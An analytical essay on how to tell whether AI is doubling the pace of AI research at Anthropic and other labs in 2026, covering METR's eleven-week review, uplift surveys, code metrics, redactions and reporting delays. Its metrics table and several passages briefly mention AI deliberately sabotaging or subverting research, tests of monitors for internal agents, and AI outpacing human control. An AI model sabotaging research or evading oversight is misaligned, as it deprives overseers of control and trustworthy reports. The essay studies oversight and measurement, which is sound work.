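The developers METR studied felt 1.2 times as fast but worked at 0.8 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their uplift would have been about 2.7 instead of four. By Greenblatt's conversion, an uplift of four more than doubles the speed of research, while an uplift of 2.7 makes it about 1.7 times as fast. An error the size METR observed would therefore be enough to make a company believe that its research had doubled in speed when it had not.

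The trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, because the tools have improved so much. By its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR had new data on how AI speeds up software developers. In a METR survey that Kwa cites, a wide range of engineers and researchers estimated their own uplift from AI at about 2x on average. METR could not check this estimate with another trial of the same kind, because too many developers were unwilling to work without AI.

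Their reluctance would bias a trial even if METR could still recruit some of them. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks three times as fast and does nothing for the rest, and the developer keeps the faster tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The trial would find that AI has no effect. An AI company could order its staff to take part, but it would lose more work the larger the uplift. If AI made them four times as productive, those in the group without AI would get only a quarter of their usual work done.

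METR has looked for a substitute in transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 of them, but the method gives only an upper limit on the productivity gain. People give an agent many jobs they would never have done by hand, and the results are worth less than the hours those jobs would have taken, so counting those hours as time saved overstates the gain.

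Despite these errors, surveys have the advantage of being quick. A company can run one within days, but it may take months to train the better models that result from faster research. Staff estimates therefore come after the capability tests but before any measured change in the pace of progress.

### Counting code

Output is a less subjective measure than opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, but does not use it to estimate that gain.

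Kwa does so with a production function. Let s be the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI:

research output = code^s × other work^(1−s)

Kwa sets s at one half, roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable, and assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

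This formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but nobody knows the true value. For labor and computing power, a similarly uncertain value determined whether a feedback loop had a ceiling. The uncertainty barely matters here, because Kwa starts from how much code researchers produced, not from how much faster AI made them work.

The uplift comes out nearly the same whether code and other work are strong complements or close substitutes. If they are strong complements, extra code is of little use by itself, so researchers will move their time to other tasks. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would have freed a lot of time for everything else. If code and other work are close substitutes, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to explain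 the same output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift with 8 times the code | Uplift with 20 times the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 | 6.0 |

The close agreement is partly luck. A higher elasticity makes extra code more valuable but also implies that AI sped up coding by less. Kwa shows that these effects cancel when code output has grown by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is very close to the eightfold increase. For a twentyfold increase, his equations give estimates from 3.4 to 6, as the last column shows. The method will therefore become less precise as code output grows, which is when a company will need it to tell whether uplift has passed 3.5.

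The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If that share was a third, eight times the code implies an uplift of 2. If it was 60%, the uplift is about 3.5. A company that kept no records of how its staff worked back then can no longer measure this share.

Each line of code may also be worth less than before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, which is Kwa's central value, the real increase is about 4.4 times. AI also probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Adjusting for both effects, Kwa estimates an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

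Code can be concise and still have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check and a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. If about two thirds of Anthropic's extra code were worth only a tenth as much per line as ordinary code, the simple formula would give an uplift of just under 2. Researchers may also write more code because coding with AI is fun.

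Kwa nevertheless thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and newer models are not much wordier, so wordiness can't explain much of the later growth. AI also helps with other work, and if it made that work only 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. His central estimate of 2.5 for coding agents alone looks reasonable, but the data would also fit an uplift well below 2 or one above 3.5.

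OpenAI also publishes measures of activity. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as the November one, announced that OpenAI's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. The company expected overall progress to rise less than these measures, because research has many other bottlenecks. The report also stated that agents in OpenAI's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure counts running time, not discoveries or better models. An agent that spent all night on a failed approach would raise it as much as one that succeeded.

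### Measuring progress itself

Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast AI improves, so the most relevant evidence is the performance of successive models. This is a lagging indicator, because by the time a new model scores above the trend, the company has already done the faster research behind it and spent months training it.

Capability indexes combine the results of many benchmarks into a single score. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not how many times better it is. A small rise in a score may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. Going from no scientific breakthroughs to a few matters far more than improving the success rate afterward. The choice of scale also affects whether progress seems to accelerate. A time horizon that grows from 4 hours to 8 and then to 16 in equal periods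 is growing at a constant rate if we count doublings, but accelerating if we count hours. So a company must fix the scale before it measures, or it could choose one that gives the answer it wants.

Indexes can also disagree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But an index based on WeirdML V2 showed no speedup. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in recent training.

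A change of slope also takes time to detect. The first sign that time horizons were growing faster rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, although results from later models confirmed it. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year and begins to rise by 20. The company tests a new model every two months, and the scores vary randomly around the trend. The table shows roughly how many models it must test before the change exceeds two standard errors, a common test for ruling out chance.

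| Typical scatter of a score | New models needed | Time from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 | 4 months |
| 2 points | 5 | 8 months |
| 4 points | 7 | 12 months |

With a scatter of two points, the company would take eight months to confirm the doubling, but on the compounding path described earlier, progress goes from twice to five times its old pace in seven months. Testing a model every month would shorten the wait only to six months. The company could act once the change exceeded one standard error, which would take four months, but it would then raise a false alarm about one time in six when nothing had changed. Anthropic's policy allows this, since it also covers expected doublings.

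Pretraining loss gives a company many more data points, because developers can record it for every training run, large or small. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text during the main stage of training, so lower is better. But if loss began to fall several times faster, that would not necessarily mean AI progress was several times as fast. The company would still need a way to estimate a model's research ability from its loss. Lower loss may also come from larger training runs or more suitable data, with or without AI's help.

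### How much of the change is due to AI?

Even a perfect measure of progress wouldn't show what caused it. Suppose a company triples its computing power and employs 50% more researchers. By Greenblatt's conversion, the extra chips speed up research by a factor of 1.64 and the extra people by a factor of 1.25, which together double its speed even if AI didn't help at all. Companies' computing power already triples in a normal year, so the company has to compare this growth with what it would have expected. An honest mistake about that baseline could make it see an acceleration that didn't happen or miss one that did.

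Progress can also become easier for a while. Davidson thinks part of the recent acceleration happened because reinforcement learning offered large gains for the effort. After a similar discovery, a company might see its models improve twice as fast and mistakenly credit the AI systems its staff were using. Progress would slow again once researchers had used up the easy gains.

Access to a company's internal data is not enough to determine how much AI is speeding up its research. METR saw much more of Anthropic's evidence than the public has, but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues report that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation plausibly caused a large part of the acceleration, so an error in this estimate would matter less for it than for a threshold on AI's contribution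 alone.

Public contests show more clearly who contributed what, though on a small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and each record comes with the change that produced it. METR has classified these changes by whether people or AI agents contributed them. A company could label its own improvements the same way, but it would have to decide how to count an idea that a researcher had while talking to a model, and most ideas may soon arise that way.

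### Which figures do companies publish?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track 14 measures together, because no single one is reliable enough. Some show how far automation has gone, while others show whether people still understand and control the research, which is separate from how fast it moves. The table compares the paper's list with Anthropic's June essay, OpenAI's November report and other public sources.

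| Metric | Public figures |
|---|---|
| Performance on research tests | Widely available |
| Research tests comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Some related studies |
| Success of a company's oversight in catching deliberate sabotage by AI | Related tests, rarely on real company systems |
| Tests for misaligned behavior | In companies' reports on new models |
| Fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Mainly outside estimates |
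| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | In neither company's report |
| How researchers spend their time | OpenAI |
| Defects in AI's work, by how closely people checked it | In neither company's report |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | In neither company's report |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Outside estimates of numbers |
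| Division of computing power between activities | Partial figures from OpenAI |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | OpenAI compares the use of agents with labor costs |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | In neither company's report |

The public figures mostly cover how capable AI is and how much work it does. Chan and colleagues note that companies will probably publish strong test results anyway, because they help with marketing and recruitment, but may leave out weak ones. Neither report includes the figures that would show how much the company relies on AI without checking its work. These figures matter most in combination. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work increased, the company would have reason to worry even if its research had not sped up.

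Several of the missing figures would be easy to produce. A company knows what it spends on computing power and staff, and it can list the actions its models may take without approval. Other measures need more work, such as using software to record how researchers spend their time, which also raises privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals.

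Some of these figures would also help identify the cause of an acceleration. Suppose progress doubles while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments grow at their usual rates, but the computing power that runs AI agents inside the company grows tenfold. Automation is then a likely cause. If the computing power for experiments had jumped instead, that increase would be the better explanation. An outsider who sees only the faster progress cannot tell these cases apart.

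## Has any of these thresholds been met?

OpenAI has declared one of the thresholds met. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the level at which a model is as useful to every researcher as a mid-career assistant. Google DeepMind rated Gemini 4 Argon below both of its levels. Whether Anthropic has met its threshold of doubling the pace of progress is disputed. In August the company wrote that its pace had not yet doubled, and in early November it warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. That same week METR, which had spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data, estimated that the pace had already roughly doubled.

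There is no dispute that Anthropic's other condition, that its models could replace its whole research staff, remains unmet. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic did describe "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

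### February: a sound conclusion on weak evidence

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) contains the company's first assessment under the new policy. It argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models pose a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence Anthropic relied on: internal tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic summarized the survey's results but kept much of the underlying evidence private.

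METR published its review on May 8. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not shown this. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

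The lack of public reports is reasonable evidence about a model that thousands of outsiders have tried for three months, but not about one that only the company's staff have used. Those internal models are the ones that would drive a feedback loop. When METR's review came out, Anthropic's researchers had been working with a more capable model, Mythos Preview, since at least March.

METR published its review in two versions. One covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it, and the other covers changes METR expected Anthropic to make in response. METR also recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

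### April: fast progress, credited to people

Mythos Preview was a large step up from earlier models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on an online forum, gives Anthropic's own estimates that its models' benchmark scores were rising 1.86 to 4.28 times as fast as before. Most of that range is above two, but Anthropic concluded in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's rate of progress.

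Anthropic's reasoning rested on what had caused the improvement. A passage that appears to come from its assessment, quoted in a technology forum discussion started by andsoitis, attributes the improvement to specific advances by human researchers, who had no meaningful help from the models available then. The company also promised to watch whether the acceleration continued and whether AI was contributing to it. This reasoning fits the policy, which counts a doubling only if research automation plausibly accounts for much of it. But only Anthropic could judge whether the explanation was true, because the history of those advances was confidential.

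The reasoning also had to fit the survey in which staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic wrote that it took this figure seriously and found it "consistent with our own internal experience of the model". In Redwood Research's response, Greenblatt asked how far the company endorsed the figure. Taken literally, it means Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up entirely and have each member of its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. He thought this very unlikely.

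Even a true fourfold uplift would not have met the threshold, at least by Greenblatt's conversion, which implies that software research would be about 2.1 times as fast. In the example from Anthropic's policy, half of normal progress comes from larger training runs, which AI does not speed up, so overall progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's two statements in April were therefore compatible, though 1.6 is much closer to the threshold than "well short" suggests.

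The forum analysis offers another explanation for the jump, an unusually large training run. Its author guesses that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview with about 10^27 operations, which would be roughly in line with the long-term trend for leading models but might be above Anthropic's own trend. If the size of the run caused the jump, later models would fall back toward the earlier pace. Nobody outside the company could test this in April, but Anthropic's next few models would show whether the faster pace had lasted.

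### August: just under two

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that by then staff were using the company's most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into production. Anthropic now acknowledged that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

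Anthropic had also become less confident, and its best tests of research tasks had saturated. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a forum post about the report, points to a section in which Anthropic showed its models' capabilities accelerating but maintained that they had not reached a doubling. According to METR's reviews, Anthropic's rating of the risk rose slightly, from "very low" in February to "low" in August, although ai.rud.is describes the rating as unchanged.

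METR also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic came much closer to conceding the point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report was 1.97 times the old pace, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

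METR is right about this. A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the error in any method of measuring AI progress, so "not yet by a factor of 2" implied more precision than the evidence supported. The public wording also left out the most useful fact, that the estimate was 1.97, so a reader could have assumed it was as low as 1.2.

The estimate's closeness to 2 matters more because Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company "observes or expects". Lifland and colleagues' estimates imply that AI's contribution to the pace was growing about 1.4-fold every six months. If the total pace was growing at that rate, it would have gone from 1.97 to 2 in about eight days. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high. If the true figure in mid-July was 1.7, the pace would have reached 2 by about the middle of October, and if it was 1.5, in December. Anthropic could have declined to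 forecast at all, but if it expected the recent trend to continue, it had reason in August to expect a doubling within months.

In its November review of the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

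Anthropic's documents on individual models gave other figures in the meantime. Mowshowitz notes that the September document on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and that one on a Haiku model, one of the company's smaller models, put it at about 1.7. In early autumn, someone who followed only the public documents would have thought Anthropic was still some way from a speedup of two.

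### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and, if so, how much of the increase was due to AI. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and its forecasts for a future model. METR also reviewed data on headcount, computing power and the use of AI, and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff.

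Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. Outsiders can date a model only by its public release, and by then staff may have been using it for months to build its successor. With the internal dates, METR could also include models that Anthropic had never released.

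Most, but not all, of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks whose results a computer or a language model can grade. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

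Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also disclosed that it has an incentive not to criticize a company's redactions, because it could lose future access by doing so.

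### How METR arrived at 1.9

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR plotted the models' scores against the internal dates and found that scores rose 1.9 times as steeply after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

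The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty over which models to include and how to construct the scale, both of which matter a great deal. To turn benchmark results into a score, METR had to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. If a benchmark has many tasks of nearly the same difficulty, a slightly better model can solve many more of them, and a modest gain in ability will look like a large one. Under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

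The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' scores, making its recent rise look steeper than it was, in which case the lower figure is closer to the truth. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case it is better to compare Anthropic's models only with each other.

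| Source of the estimate | Pace relative to earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's private report, one indicator, July | 1.97 |
| METR's main benchmark analysis, October | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

If we treat the interval in the second row as a probability distribution around 1.9, the chance that the true figure was at least two is roughly 40%. The public benchmark evidence therefore makes a doubling plausible, but slightly less likely than not. METR's firmer conclusion depends on evidence that Anthropic did not allow it to publish.

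### How much of it was AI?

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. For readers who trust METR's reading of data they cannot see, this largely answers the suggestion that an unusually big training run explained all the acceleration since Mythos Preview. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

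That share means AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). This is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's threshold counts the total speedup. Even if AI's true share were half, automation would still plausibly account for much of the speedup.

The 80% figure is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup, and both could be right about their own parts of the company.

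In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Greenblatt's conversion implies that an uplift of 12 would make research almost four times as fast, well above anything METR measured. Cotra finds that the figure of 12 agrees surprisingly well with her own estimate of ten. The polls cannot show which conversion is better.

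METR found no shortage of computing power or data, and no strongly diminishing returns, that would stop progress from speeding up further. This finding is directly relevant to the objection that a software feedback loop would soon run out of computing power for experiments. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, so economists who study that objection cannot use the finding to improve their estimates.

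### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic could redact anything in METR's reports that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to explain without revealing the redacted material.

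Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, because a method that makes AI research faster could help a competitor start or strengthen its own feedback loop. Publishing all the evidence might therefore cause the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell which ones serve which purpose. METR did not endorse the company's reasoning, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

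Anthropic and METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety research, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. The check might also have helped show what caused any speedup, since a company can progress faster without any help from AI by moving computing power from safety to capabilities.

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the estimate of how much of the acceleration is due to AI, so outsiders have almost no way to check that half of the threshold. They can at least argue about the other half, the size of the acceleration, because METR published the benchmark analysis and Epoch AI can test the public models itself.

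### "May imminently meet"

Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The statement appeared in the document for its public share offering, which was planned for later that month.

The sentence went well beyond Anthropic's August position of "not yet", but it did not declare that the threshold had been met. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts, so if Anthropic expected to observe one soon, it had already met the threshold. With the word "may", Anthropic avoided saying that it expected a doubling and presented it as a possibility for which investors should be prepared. A company could hold that position for months while its estimate rose from just below a doubling to well above one.

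Cotra took the simpler view that Anthropic had already met the threshold. She thought both parts of the policy's test were satisfied because METR had found that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main cause. If the policy is read this way, her case is fairly strong, and it does not depend on her more speculative forecast that the acceleration will compound.

Anthropic and METR are closer than their wording suggests. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

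### The case that Anthropic has not met it

METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to grade, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. Models could be improving twice as fast at programming problems but hardly any faster at open-ended work, such as choosing a research direction. The average pace of progress would then be well short of double. METR lists this among the reasons its figure could be too high. But nobody has a good way to measure progress on open-ended work, so if Anthropic had to show a doubling there too, it probably never could.

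The forum analysis of Mythos Preview adds that Anthropic's training may focus more on the benchmarks in its own index than on those Epoch AI uses. Its scores on that index would then rise faster than its models' general ability. This conflicts with one of METR's interpretations of the comparison across developers, that Anthropic tunes its models less than others do. The public evidence does not show which is right. Saturated benchmarks cause the opposite error, making scores rise more slowly than ability.

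*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) raises a different objection, about the shape of the curve. It redraws METR's graph in several ways and finds that the data also fit a single large jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The shape matters for predicting later growth. In an invented example, a company that gains 10 points in one jump and 15 more over the rest of the year ends up level with one that gains 25 points steadily. The next year, the first company gains 15 points and the second gains 25, because only the second has lastingly changed its pace. METR considered and rejected a jump with no lasting acceleration, but dprkay's version includes both a jump and lasting acceleration.

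Much of this dispute depends on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that, with only the public models, someone could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. But dprkay points out that two of them appear on the graph at the same dates as public models and score within two points of them. Each may be a version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart, in which case it adds less independent evidence than a separate model would.

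METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, which is the company's fastest earlier pace. METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, and noted that this period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. By dprkay's account, the index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. At 1.9 times the old pace, that implies an earlier rate of about 15. If Anthropic's fastest earlier pace had been 18 points a year, the threshold would be twice that, or 36, and the company would still be well below it.

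The baseline could just as easily be too high. AI was already helping with programming in 2025, so progress without it would have been slower than METR's average, and the true acceleration larger. Anthropic could resolve this part of the dispute by publishing its baseline rate, a single number that would be unlikely to help a competitor.

Together, these objections justify doubt about whether the pace has doubled, but they are much weaker evidence that Anthropic is well below its threshold. Even in dprkay's alternative, progress runs at 1.63 times the earlier rate after a large jump. At the growth rate used above, it would reach twice the earlier rate in three and a half months.

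### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra was less disputed, partly because the company's High level is much easier to reach. Its October figures on its agents support the rating. An assistant that completes almost half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help is plausibly as useful as a mid-career engineer, although it is far less reliable than an engineer on longer tasks.

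The same figures are evidence against the Critical level, because no one would expect a superhuman research scientist to fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI also has not reported anything close to a sustained fivefold pace. Under the High rating, the company must therefore meet its High security standard but can continue development.

Google DeepMind listed both of its levels, for acceleration and automation, as "not reached" in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below those levels, and FutureSearch considers the company's test results still significantly short of them. FutureSearch estimates about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report a crossing before the end of 2027.

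That forecast looks low compared with Lifland and colleagues' expectation that AI will outdo the best human researchers in 2027. Part of the difference is that FutureSearch is forecasting a report, which would require Google DeepMind to cross a level, notice and say so. Google DeepMind's models may also be contributing less to research than Anthropic's do. No outsider has published an assessment that would distinguish between these explanations. METR's *Updates* describes a test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its internal agents, in which two researchers found new vulnerabilities over three weeks. It doesn't list a study of acceleration at OpenAI or Google DeepMind like the one at Anthropic.

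The companies' ratings are hard to compare because each uses its own definition. The next table applies all three policies to one company, Anthropic, using METR's findings for October and the earlier estimates of researcher uplift.

| Threshold | Would Anthropic have met it in October 2026? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: a mid-career assistant for every researcher | Very probably |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration: substantially above historical rates | Probably |
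| Anthropic: doubled progress | Borderline |
| Google DeepMind, automation: any AI research team | Probably not |
| OpenAI, Critical: fivefold pace or a superhuman research scientist | No |
| Anthropic: all research staff replaced | No |

Anthropic would probably have declared a threshold met under OpenAI's rules in the spring, when Kwa's central estimate of Anthropic's researcher uplift was already 2.5. Google DeepMind's rules would probably now require Anthropic to have a safety case before using its models internally on a large scale. Under its own rules, Anthropic could still describe the threshold as not yet met.

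### Who decides a borderline case?

Anthropic decides whether it has met its own threshold. METR, which took part by invitation, could examine the evidence and publish a different opinion, but it could not make that decision. Mowshowitz pointed out at the time, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report but had not done so for the August report. He thought it should at least request one for the next report.

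Anthropic also writes the test it applies. In April it clarified that the doubling referred to AI progress, and it settled the baseline in the version that took effect on July 8, a week before the date for which METR later judged the models. There is no sign that Anthropic chose the baseline to avoid a declaration, and the earlier wording needed fixing. But a borderline result depends on these details, and the people who settled them could see the internal estimates.

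When the evidence is this uncertain, whether a threshold has been met depends mostly on the standard of proof. Anthropic's policy requires a "plausible" link to automation but does not specify how certain the doubling itself must be. Three possible standards each lead to a different answer.

| The company must act when... | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| it cannot rule out a doubling | Met | Met |
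| a doubling is more likely than not | Narrowly missed, on Anthropic's figures | Too close to call |
| a doubling is clear despite measurement error | Not met | Not met |

In February, when Anthropic still had its lower threshold for entry-level research work, it asked whether it could rule out that a model had reached that threshold. By that standard, its private statement that it plausibly exceeded a factor of two would have been enough for a declaration in August. The strictest standard would require the lower end of the interval to pass two. With an interval as wide as METR's, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before that happened, and by then progress would be well beyond the pace at which the company had meant to respond.

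On September 12, while METR was still at work and before any threshold had been declared met, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI. He warned that AI's growing role in building its successors could outpace people's ability to control it. Chan and Huamani report that he also called for outside evaluators inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

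Such evaluators would still need the company's permission to publish their findings. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz suggests that legislators use a subpoena to get METR's full report. They could then read the redacted evidence without Anthropic having to show it to competitors.

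## Would there be time to put the safeguards in place?

It took until November to get an outside opinion on whether the models Anthropic had in July met its threshold, and AI progress continued in the meantime. Anthropic's reporting rules allow up to seven months between a model meeting the threshold and the first public account of it. Some of the safeguards would take longer than that to build. OpenAI added others within weeks in 2026, but it had to pause some of its training to do so.

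### From the threshold to a public report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Version 3.4 of the policy added this allowance so that staff would not have to incorporate very recent changes at short notice.

Suppose a model meets the threshold the day after a report's coverage date. That report comes out a month later and need not mention the model. The next report may follow six months after that, so the public could wait seven months to read about the model. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, so a second opinion could take about eight months.

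Between reports, a separate rule requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analyzed. The 30 days start when the company makes this determination, not when its staff begin using the model, and the policy sets no limit on how long the determination may take. If staff began using a model in March and Anthropic made the determination in June, the analysis would not be due until July.

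Anthropic could close this gap by starting the clock on a date that doesn't depend on judgment, such as the day a model becomes available to most employees. The policy already has one such criterion, which requires a Risk Report to cover any internal model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But by the time a model is doing that, much of the acceleration may already have happened.

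The August report came out on August 14 with a coverage date of July 15, the full lag allowed. Mowshowitz remarked that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic also revealed in the report that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

METR published its review of the section on automated research on November 5, 113 days after the coverage date. Part of the delay came from the eleven-week study that METR carried out alongside the review, but a much lighter review took almost as long. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and published on October 20, after 97 days. METR's review of the February report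 also came out more than two months after the report. Anthropic does not promise to wait for its reviewers before deciding whether to go ahead, though it says it will try to move toward a process in which they finish before the board reviews the report.

### What a delay costs

A delay matters more when research moves faster. If research runs at s times its ordinary pace, a delay of D months allows as much progress as would ordinarily take D × s months. The table applies this to the 30-day rule, the wait for METR's review and the longest possible wait for a Risk Report.

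| Delay | At 2 times the ordinary pace | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (rule for internal models) | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 3.7 months (July 15 to November 5) | 7 months | 19 months | 37 months |
| 7 months (longest wait for a Risk Report) | 14 months | 35 months | 70 months |

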